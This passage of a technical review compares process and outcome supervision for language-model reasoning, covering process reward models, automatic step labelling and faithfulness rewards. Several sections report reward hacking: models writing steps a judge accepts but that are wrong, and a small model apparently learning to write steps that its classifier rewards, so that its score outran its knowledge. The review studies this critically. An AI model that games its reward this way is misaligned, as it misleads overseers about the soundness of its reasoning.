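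The trained model can score solutions that no person has seen. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities to get one score for a whole solution: the estimated probability that every step is right. The table shows this calculation for two of the Eiffel Tower traces, with made-up probabilities in brackets.

| | Sound trace | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: year the tower was complete | 1889 (0.80) | 1887 (0.80) |
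| Step 2: year Victoria died | 1901 (0.90) | 1901 (0.90) |
| Step 3: subtraction | 1901 − 1889 = 12 (0.98) | 1901 − 1887 = 12 (0.05) |
| Score | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Label from the final answer alone | right | right |

Outcome supervision rates the two traces equally, but their step scores differ by a factor of about 20. The process reward model has not learned when the tower was finished, so it gives both dates the same probability and detects only the subtraction error. A trace with the false date and a correct subtraction, which answers 14, would also score 0.71. Like a human reviewer, a process reward model can detect a false premise only if it has the relevant knowledge.

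Multiplying the step scores also penalises long solutions. A solution with twenty steps scored 0.98 each gets 0.67 overall, while one with five steps scored 0.95 each gets 0.77. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score instead, which made little difference. It solved 77.6% of problems, compared with 78.2% for the product.

Developers can use the score to choose among solutions or to train the model that writes them. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* solutions and software returns the one with the highest score. Selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so each solution it writes is as likely to contain an error as before. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring steps or solutions.

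### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Their annotators produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. To get the most from so few labels, they labelled only solutions to problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

They also compared two ways of training the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions. One version imitated the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of process supervision because they show each step. The other started from five worked examples and trained on its own solutions that ended in the right answer.

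Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and software chose one by voting or with a reward model. People checked the reasoning on 200 problems that each system had answered correctly, to measure how often it was wrong.

| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
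| Human-written solutions | Voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

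With voting, the two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made mistakes in its steps in nearly twice as many of its correct answers. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get the right answer, 12.

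The human step labels made little difference. With the same model writing the solutions, replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 14.1% and right answers with a wrong step from 4.4% to 3.5%. The drop to 3.5% is well within the uncertainty from rater disagreement, since that figure would be 0.5% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 6.5% if one rater was enough. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating human-written solutions and from using a reward model of either kind.

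The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned something close to step checking. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than solving the problem internally and comparing answers. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The two reward models were also related, because the researchers had too few human labels to train the process reward model from scratch and started it from the outcome reward model's parameters.

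The scores also helped the system decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. This implies that for every 100 problems, it declined about 12 of the 14 it would have got wrong and about 18 it would have got right.

These error rates are dated. A mid-sized open model from 2024 solves about 95% of GSM8K problems with a single trace, so step labels can now improve answers to these problems only slightly.

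### The 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human preferences), harder problems (competition questions from the MATH dataset) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They gave the labellers the correct final answers but not worked solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

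In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people chose among several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. This resembles trace editing, and it worked poorly. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, and others needed constant correction, so the researchers switched to labelling complete solutions.

The researchers chose convincing wrong solutions for people to label, because a solution with an obvious mistake adds little to what the reward model has already learned. In each of ten rounds, GPT-4 wrote many solutions, the latest process reward model ranked them, and people labelled the highest-ranked ones that had wrong final answers. The reward model had scored at least one step in each of these too highly, so the labels showed where it needed to improve. The researchers retrained it between rounds. Only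 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were right, so the reward model still trained on many correct steps.

In the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The solution that the process reward model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did slightly better than voting, and the process reward model clearly beat both, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions.

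The researchers also tried the same reward models on recent American school exams (AP) and maths competitions (AMC), which came out after GPT-4's training data was collected. This time they used the models to choose from 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | Voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
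| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model was trained only on maths problems, so its lead in chemistry and physics suggests that some of what it learned carries over to other quantitative subjects. On all three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than voting.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the process reward model had solutions that were convincing but wrong. A fair comparison would have required people to label huge numbers of new solutions, so the researchers used the large process reward model to label them instead, and trained small reward models on those labels. The small models started from a language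 model pre-trained with about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4.

All the small reward models trained on the same solutions and differed only in the labels:

- **Step labels** came from the large reward model and stopped at the first wrong step.
- **Strict outcome labels** also came from the large reward model, which counted a solution as right only if every step was right.
- **Final-answer labels** came from an automatic check of the answer.

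Step labels gave the best results for every amount of training data. Strict outcome labels gave better results than final-answer labels, which shows that rewarding solutions that reach right answers through wrong steps is harmful. Step labels and strict outcome labels contain the same information about correct solutions, so the remaining advantage of step labels comes from showing where the first mistake is in incorrect ones. In another experiment, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label was about 2.6 times more efficient than choosing solutions at random.

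Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between step and outcome labels. In the small-scale results, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels outperformed outcome labels as the number of step labels grew. This explanation is plausible, but the controlled comparison measures the value of locating mistakes when the labels come from a model trained on human labels, rather than directly from people.

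The researchers present their work as a way to mitigate hallucinations, but they measured only final-answer accuracy. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they didn't report how many selected solutions contained a wrong step. The process reward model made it more likely that a user would get a sound solution from the 1,860, but GPT-4 was never trained on the rewards, so it wrote false steps as often as before.

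### Correcting steps while labelling them

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) combined trace editing with step labels. Its 485 tasks require a model to use several tools in turn, such as a search engine, a calculator or a weather service. Annotators judged each step as the model produced it. When a step was wrong, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. This produced 1,731 step labels and paired each wrong step with a human correction.

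The researchers used these pairs to test how well 16 models could judge steps. Each model had to choose the better of the original step and the human correction, with half a point for a tie, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 80%, and the average was 68%. Models that judged steps well also tended to complete more tasks themselves (correlation 0.63).

Nath and colleagues used the human labels only for testing. To train reward models, they had GPT-4o judge and rewrite steps on a separate set of tasks. The reward models then chose among 30 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B at each ToolComp task. The process reward model chose a correct attempt 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. When Llama had first been trained on good solutions, the process reward model's rate rose to 60.3%, about 11 percentage points above the outcome reward model's.

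Those results depend heavily on how the researchers combined the step scores. Ranking each attempt by its highest-scoring step gave 60.3%. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gave 23.1%, and using the lowest score gave 23.7%, both well below the outcome reward model's result. The researchers appear to have chosen the rule on the same tasks they used for the comparison, which probably inflates the process reward model's result.

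Their explanation is that a model using tools often recovers from a bad step, so rules that penalise every mistake reject attempts that eventually succeed. The best step also tends to come late, when the model is close to succeeding. This scoring method makes sense for choosing right answers, but the score no longer estimates whether all the steps are right, since an attempt with three false statements and one excellent step can get a top score.

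### Labelling the type of error

In FG-PRM, Li and colleagues trained reward models to recognise their six types of hallucination: calculation errors, factual errors, fabrications, and steps that contradict the user's information, the user's instructions or earlier steps.

No people labelled these errors in the training data. The researchers started from correct solutions and had Llama 3 70B identify steps where a given type of error could occur and write faulty versions of them, so the type and position of each error were known in advance. They trained a separate process reward model for each type of error and combined the six scores to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. The table shows accuracy with one of the two base models they tried.

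| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 88% | 48% |
| Process reward model, human step labels | 89% | 53% |
| Process reward model, automatic step labels | 91% | 54% |
| One reward model, synthetic errors without types | 89% | 54% |
| Six outcome reward models, one per type | 89% | 53% |
| Six process reward models, one per type | 94% | 57% |

Two other versions were trained on the same synthetic errors and did worse, so the errors alone don't explain the gain. One used a single process reward model, and the other used six outcome reward models, which judge whole solutions instead of steps. But the margins are small. If the test used the 100 problems that Li and colleagues describe sampling from each benchmark, the difference between 94% and 91% is three problems.

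Li and colleagues call this test "hallucination mitigation", although it counts right answers to maths problems. In a separate detection test, their reward models were best at finding inconsistencies within a solution. They were worse than ChatGPT and Claude at finding factual errors and fabrications, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small models' limited knowledge. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those models make themselves.

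### Why machines took over the labelling

Human step labels are expensive, and they also go out of date. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a model's outputs change during reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the old outputs then has to score text that is less and less like the text people labelled. New labels would help, but developers would need them throughout training.

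If the final answer is known, software can label a step by having the model continue from it many times and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. If 2 of 16 do, the step gets a value of 0.125. Math-Shepherd, which supplied the automatic labels in the table above, uses this approach. Its labels did slightly better than human labels there, but the comparison is uneven because it provided 12,000 training examples, while the human-labelled set had about 700 from each benchmark.

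A value of this kind measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. The false date 1887 would get a low value, because most continuations would answer 14. But the false remark about a candle in the coffee-bean riddle could get a high value, since the model still found the right answer. A true step could also get a low value if the model usually makes a mistake afterwards.

These values can be misleading when used as rewards. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. The table shows how that chance changes after each step of two solutions.

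| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Right solution | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Adding up the values favours the wrong solution, because it looked promising for longer. The changes always add up to more for the right solution, because the intermediate values cancel out and leave only the final result minus the starting chance. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves more generally that rewarding the change, which it calls the advantage, leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the value can lead to worse behaviour. Rewarding the change can make training faster, but because of the cancellation it gives a model no more incentive to avoid harmless false statements than rewarding the final answer does.

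Many developers therefore reward the final answer directly, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, report that the training of reasoning models relies increasingly on such checkable rewards. These rewards are easy to obtain when software can verify the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that they are also hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, whereas a process reward model is learned and can be biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as more informative but harder to collect and easier to exploit.

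Step-level feedback hasn't disappeared, but software now provides most of it. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared step and outcome rewards on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their software gave a step credit if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. The reward was

*R* = λ × (share of steps that match) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

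with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. The accuracy figures below cover 1,319 test problems, and the last three columns cover 45 of them.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Matching steps | Difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 steps |
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 steps |
| Mostly steps (λ = 0.9) | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 steps |
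| Half and half (λ = 0.5) | 57.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Mostly answers (λ = 0.1) | 49.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Answers only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 steps |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers, 10 points more than rewarding only answers. It also produced the fewest valid traces, meaning traces free of contradictions and unsupported jumps. Palandye and colleagues state in their abstract that step rewards made the reasoning more valid and closer to the reference length, but their table shows the opposite. The validity gap is 10 traces against 18 on 45 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still shows why a gain in accuracy isn't evidence of better reasoning.

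The reward may be part of the problem, because it depends on the numbers in a solution, not the sentences. The solution with "2 days in a day" would probably receive the full reward, because 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are the expected calculations. A correct solution that used a different method could receive much less. People still contribute indirectly, through the reference solutions they wrote.

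### Can final answers provide enough information?

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning to locate mistakes from final answers alone isn't fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. Their method takes solutions with only a total reward and fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. Developers can then use these step rewards as if people had supplied them.

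Let *n* be the number of solutions in the data, *H* the number of steps in each, and *M* the number of candidate reward functions. With probability 1 − δ, the error in predicting how well a new model will perform is at most about

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × ln(*M*/δ) / *n*)

*C* measures how well the data covers the new model's choices. It is the largest ratio of how often the new model makes a choice in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data made it. If the new model relies on choices that are rare in the data, *C* is large and the method needs more solutions.

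The proof rests on the idea that errors in the step rewards can't keep cancelling out. Suppose the function overrates the beginning of one solution and underrates its ending by the same amount, so the total is correct. If other solutions pass through the same situation halfway, the overrated beginning will sometimes occur with a different ending, and the totals will reveal the mistake.

This guarantee leaves out much of what matters for hallucination:

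- **It concerns total reward, not truth.** The total must equal the sum of the step rewards, and the candidate functions must include the true one. If the total records only whether the final answer is right, a model that always reaches it through cancelling errors is optimal.
- **It is weak for ordinary text.** In a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions with different beginnings never reach the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, *C* becomes a ratio between whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely to make each of 20 choices, the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.
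- **It covers fixed data.** The solutions must come from one model before the new training begins. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model usually generates new solutions as it changes, and Jia and colleagues leave that case for future work.

Even when the conditions hold, "no more difficult" allows for a large practical difference, because the number of solutions in the bound grows with the cube of the number of steps. For 20 steps, the cube is 8,000. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from limitations of the training algorithms. Their theorem is compatible with that view but doesn't establish it for language models. It is also compatible with Lightman and colleagues' finding that step labels work better when both methods have the same limited number of solutions.

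### Steps that only look right

Critics of process supervision often object that it rewards steps a judge approves of, which aren't always correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A reward is a simplified stand-in for what people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Strong training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that exploit the difference between the reward and what people want.

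Process reward models do make such mistakes. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 possible outcomes but found only five in which the contents match, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls in the colour Alice moved. The process reward model accepted the plausible count and the wrong answer of 1/6.

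Searching for high scores makes errors like this more likely to appear. On the easiest MATH problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as it chose from more solutions, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly. The process reward model's accuracy did not fall, but best-of-*N* selection is a mild test because GPT-4 wasn't adapting to the scores. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, and an experiment by Palandye and colleagues suggests how it can go wrong. Their model trained on step rewards alone wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

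*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a related risk that training may favour fluent but incorrect reasoning if wrong solutions can receive bonuses for steps that look good.

Uesato and colleagues' results are more reassuring. After reinforcement learning with the process reward model, 3.8% of solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% when they used the reward model only to choose among solutions. But the measurements were noisy, and people checked the steps, so a wrong step that convinced them would have counted as correct.

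Returning to outcome rewards doesn't solve the problem, because rewarding the final answer doesn't directly reward sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that it can encourage a model to guess the answer and invent a justification. In the model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers, a fifth of the right answers had a wrong step, which is consistent with this concern.

Several researchers therefore combine the two kinds of reward and let the final answer dominate. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes comparing wrong solutions only with one another. If three wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, subtracting their average gives bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. This still favours the better attempts, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from high step scores. Palandye and colleagues' results also support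 a mixture. Adding a 10% weight for the final answer raised the share of valid traces from 22% to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

Developers can also improve the judge by labelling convincing wrong solutions, which targets the steps that look right but aren't. Lightman and colleagues used this method, which needs repeating as the model changes. When they tried repeated retraining in small-scale experiments, it was unstable and brought no improvement.

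Another approach replaces the learned judge with a formal check where one exists. *Rubric as Reward* gives separate credit for a right answer and for steps that pass Z3, a program that tests whether statements are logically consistent. Fluent wording doesn't affect Z3's result, but Z3 can only test a step against the premises it is given. If those premises wrongly give 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, it will accept the subtraction that gives 14.

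## Does step-level training reduce factual errors as well as mathematical ones?

Step-level training can make a model stick more closely to a source text, but there is little evidence that human feedback on steps makes a model's own knowledge more accurate. In the most relevant experiment with human corrections, accuracy rose on questions about sport but barely changed on questions that each need different facts. The clearest reductions in unsupported claims come from experiments where software judges the steps.

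Factual steps are harder to label than arithmetic ones. A labeller can check a sum by working it out but needs a source to check a date, and even a true date may not be supported by the source supplied with the task. Two careful labellers may therefore disagree, one marking the step as right and the other as unsupported. Yu and colleagues also point out that a fact checker can miss an invalid inference, so checking facts alone isn't enough.

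Learning a fact also carries over to other problems less than learning a mathematical step does. A model that learns to borrow correctly can do so in every subtraction, but learning the Eiffel Tower's completion date doesn't help it date any other building. Unless training teaches facts one at a time, it has to teach a habit, such as keeping to the source, recalling known facts more reliably or admitting ignorance.

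### People's corrections to factual reasoning

In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (2024), Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues had ten annotators correct models' reasoning over about a month. They collected feedback on 1,565 answers to StrategyQA questions and 796 answers to sports questions, which ask whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. A sentence about an ice-hockey player performing a football move, for example, is implausible.

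The annotators edited each answer and its explanation until both were correct. They also identified the types of error and described what was wrong and where. In one example, the model correctly names Robin Williams as the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* but adds that he is still alive. The correction gives 2014 as the year of his death.

Most of the faults in the answers were factual. On StrategyQA, 50.4% of the answers lacked a necessary fact and 27.6% contained a false one, while only 11.2% were logically inconsistent. The sports answers showed a similar pattern, so this data is a better test of factual correction than the mathematical datasets.

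The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the feedback in three ways and tested it on about 200 new questions of each kind.

| Method | StrategyQA | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with four worked examples, no training | 60.40% | 59.66% |
| Training to write correct answers and describe errors | 60.84% | 74.66% |
| The same, with a vote that gives less weight to answers the model judges faulty | 57.92% | 68.16% |
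| Training to revise a faulty answer | 55.45% | 75.83% |

The best result on StrategyQA beats prompting by about one question, while the best on sports beats it by about 32. A likely reason is that the sports questions reuse a limited set of facts about which players and terms belong to which sport, whereas StrategyQA questions have little in common. Cai and colleagues also found almost no gain on StrategyQA when people edited the traces directly.

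Even the sports result doesn't show that correcting steps caused the improvement. The trained models had seen hundreds of examples of a narrow task, while the prompted model had seen four. Joshi and colleagues didn't train a version on the right answers alone, which would have separated the effect of corrected reasoning from that of practice. The extra feedback added little, and sports accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.5% when the researchers left out the error descriptions. Because they scored only final answers, the results don't show whether the new reasoning contained fewer false statements.

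In a test of whether training had made the model better at judging answers, it flagged every faulty answer in a further set of StrategyQA examples, but also 71% of the sound ones. Its overall accuracy was 89.5%, while a rule that called every answer faulty would have scored 85.7%.

### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

In the following experiments, software rather than people judges each part of a reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the parts that pass.

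Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose a reward of this kind for questions with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia. A language model gives each sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total is

*R* = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

If the evidence gives both dates in the Eiffel Tower question and the checker treats the subtraction as neutral, the possible responses earn these rewards.

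| Response | Final-answer reward | With sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace, answers 12 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Errors that cancel, answers 12 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong subtraction, answers 22 | 0 | 0.67 |
| False date, answers 14 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The sentence scores distinguish a trace with sound reasoning from one that reaches the right answer by luck. Training also treats sentences individually, making supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, whether or not the final answer is right.

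*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithRL, a stricter method for small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied passage. If the answer is wrong, the method penalises the whole trace. If the answer is right, each sentence scores +1 if a checking program finds support for it in the passage and −1 if it doesn't. Models can exploit this reward by writing true sentences that add nothing, so the method also penalises repetition.

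FaithRL adds an automated form of trace editing. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the software cuts the trace there and has the model write a new ending from the supported part. Training can then compare two endings that share the same beginning.

The researchers trained three models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five sets of reading questions. The table gives the average share of answers that a language model judged to be supported by the passage.

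| Training | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 66.2% | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Final-answer reward | 77.3% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Li and Ng's reward | 69.5% | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 83.5% | 91.5% |

FaithRL did best on all three models, though it gained only one or two points on the two that already stayed fairly close to the passage. It also scored highest on answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. For the DeepSeek model, that score rose from 44.9 to 62.3.

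Nie and colleagues also measured unsupported claims in the reasoning, which few studies do. On questions about news articles, another language model judged 21.0% of the sentences in the DeepSeek model's traces to be unsupported when the answer was right, and 40.6% when it was wrong. After training with FaithRL, these shares fell to 7.5% and 13.9%. For the larger Qwen model, they fell from 8.3% to 5.4% when the answer was right and from 19.7% to 11.5% when it was wrong.

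When training rewarded only final answers, by contrast, the DeepSeek model's answers to the news questions became better supported, but more of its traces contained unsupported sentences. To find out whether such sentences matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. The untrained model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these. That rate is inflated because, out of every five questions, the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors, but it shows that a misreading in the trace can reappear in a later answer.

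The sentence rewards may not account for most of the improvement. When the researchers removed the cutting and regenerating but kept the rewards, the DeepSeek model's average support was 67.2%, only one point above the untrained model. The success of the combined method seems to have depended on showing the model a better continuation from the point where it went wrong.

These results measure whether the passage supports what the model writes, not whether it is true, so FaithRL would reward a model for copying a mistake from the passage. The judges were language models, and Nie and colleagues call for more human evaluation.

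### Facts the model already knows

A model can state a fact correctly when asked directly but get it wrong during a long reasoning trace. To test how often this happens, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, used a stronger model to find the false statement in each wrong solution and turn it into a separate question. If the original model answered that question correctly, it had the knowledge, and the surrounding reasoning had caused the error.

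Of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 2,500 solutions, 33.7% were wrong. Errors about facts the model had learned accounted for 22.8 percentage points, and missing knowledge for only 3.8. But the researchers drew the problems from a dataset they also use for mathematical training, so many of these facts may be mathematical. A model would probably lack more of the facts it needed to answer questions about obscure people or dates.

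The SSC-GRPO method needs no outside evidence. The model solves each problem eight times, then judges whether each step agrees with, contradicts or is neutral towards each of the other seven solutions. Agreement scores +1 and contradiction scores −1. Solutions with right answers have a weight of 0.8, and those with wrong answers have a weight of 0.2.

Suppose six Eiffel Tower traces give the year 1889 and the final answer 12, and two give 1887 and 14. A step that gives 1889 scores 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 3.6, and one that gives 1887 scores 1 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.8 = −4.6. Training uses these scores to adjust, by at most 20%, how much each step gains or loses from the reward for the whole solution.

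If all eight traces wrongly state 1887, they agree, so each step that states it scores +1.4. All eight answers are also wrong, so none does better than the group's average and the question provides no training signal. The method therefore misses a gap in knowledge that all the traces share, as does Cai and colleagues' disagreement filter.

After step-level training, the share of solutions with errors about facts the model knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, while the share with errors from missing knowledge fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. One would expect this if the training improves recall without supplying new facts. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from rewarding final answers alone. The comparison also leaves out false statements in solutions that reached the right answer.

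Hu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions that require combining facts, then tested them on three benchmarks. HaluEval tests whether models can tell which answers are factual, TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common falsehoods, and HotpotQA tests whether they can combine several facts. Rewarding final answers improved all nine results, and SSC-GRPO added another 0.6 to 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues also reran Li and Ng's reward with the same data. It beat the final-answer reward in six of the nine comparisons and lost in three, including a 5.4-point deficit for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on TruthfulQA.

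### When the checker also keeps the score

*Trustworthy Reasoning* (Jiao, Zhang and Li, 2025) reports the largest improvement, but its result is also the hardest to believe. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise factual errors in reasoning and used its output as a reward. To make training data, they had DeepSeek-R1 turn about 6,000 Wikipedia extracts into questions with worked reasoning, then used software to insert errors by replacing names, dates and places with others of the same type. In one biography, the software replaced the name of the Victorian poet Adelaide Anne Procter with Gene Wilder's but left the dates 1825 to 1864 unchanged.

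The best classifier was right on 97.2% of the test items, but always choosing the more common label would have scored 86.9%. Random swaps are also easier to spot than plausible mistakes, such as writing 1887 instead of 1889.

The reward combined the share of steps the classifier accepted with scores for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. The baseline was each model before this training.

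| Model | Steps judged factual before | Steps judged factual after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B, distilled | 42.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B, distilled and trained on maths | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 71.4% | 80.2% |

By this measure, the smallest model ended up more factual than OpenAI's o1, which scored 82.6%, and the full DeepSeek-R1, which scored 76.9%. A model with half a billion parameters can't plausibly contain more factual knowledge than those systems. More likely, it learned to write the kind of steps the classifier accepts.

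The classifier that supplied the reward also appears to have supplied the scores, and it was given only the question and the step, without a source. When Jiao and colleagues left its outputs out of the reward, the smallest model scored 43.5%, so the reward clearly caused the change in score. This does not establish whether the steps became more truthful. An independent check against sources would help settle that, and the test set of 100 questions is small enough for people to do one.

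### Does training for reasoning make models less factual?

The answer depends on how developers train the model and on what the test measures. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 difficult factual questions, and TriviaQA, which has 17,944 easier ones. The models had to answer from memory. The table shows the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

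| How developers trained the reasoning model | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating long traces, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitating long traces only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with both trace imitation and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. All three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, and all five trained only to imitate traces had a lower average across the two tests.

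The training recipe may not be the cause, though. These models come from different developers, who used different data, rewards and starting models. One of the four improvements comes from comparing Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, which tests the use of reasoning, not the training. Yao and colleagues also found that some models repeated the same flawed idea in new words, or gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning. A model that keeps repeating itself loses accuracy without necessarily stating anything false.

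Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". If one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, and another gets 40 right, 10 wrong and declines 50, both score 40%, even though the first has made six times as many false claims.

Li and Ng compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning models did markedly worse than their non-reasoning counterparts on three tests of hallucination, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Both their study and Yao and colleagues' compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. R1 recalled more facts in Yao and colleagues' tests but hallucinated more in Li and Ng's. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at recalling facts and worse at rejecting falsehoods.

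Li and Ng offer a theory of why final-answer rewards might cause the problem. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training has no correct answer to reinforce. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, sixteen independent attempts all fail 85% of the time. This explains why confident errors survive training. To explain new errors, they argue that searching for rewarded answers keeps the model's output varied, and that more varied output is more likely to contain hallucinations.

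Yu and colleagues looked for a study showing that one specified change, with everything else held constant, improved reasoning and lowered factual reliability, each by more than a set margin. None of the 58 sources they reviewed did so. The 12-pair comparison fell short because data, rewards and training methods changed together, and because it lacked a separate measure of reasoning ability.

This finding doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, because most of the studies weren't designed to meet the standard, and the standard excludes some real damage. It excludes cases where a model loses facts without reasoning any better, and losses that are probably real but imprecisely measured. For example, if the margin is 2 points and the estimated loss is 4, with a plausible range of 1 to 7, the loss doesn't meet the standard because it could be smaller than the margin.

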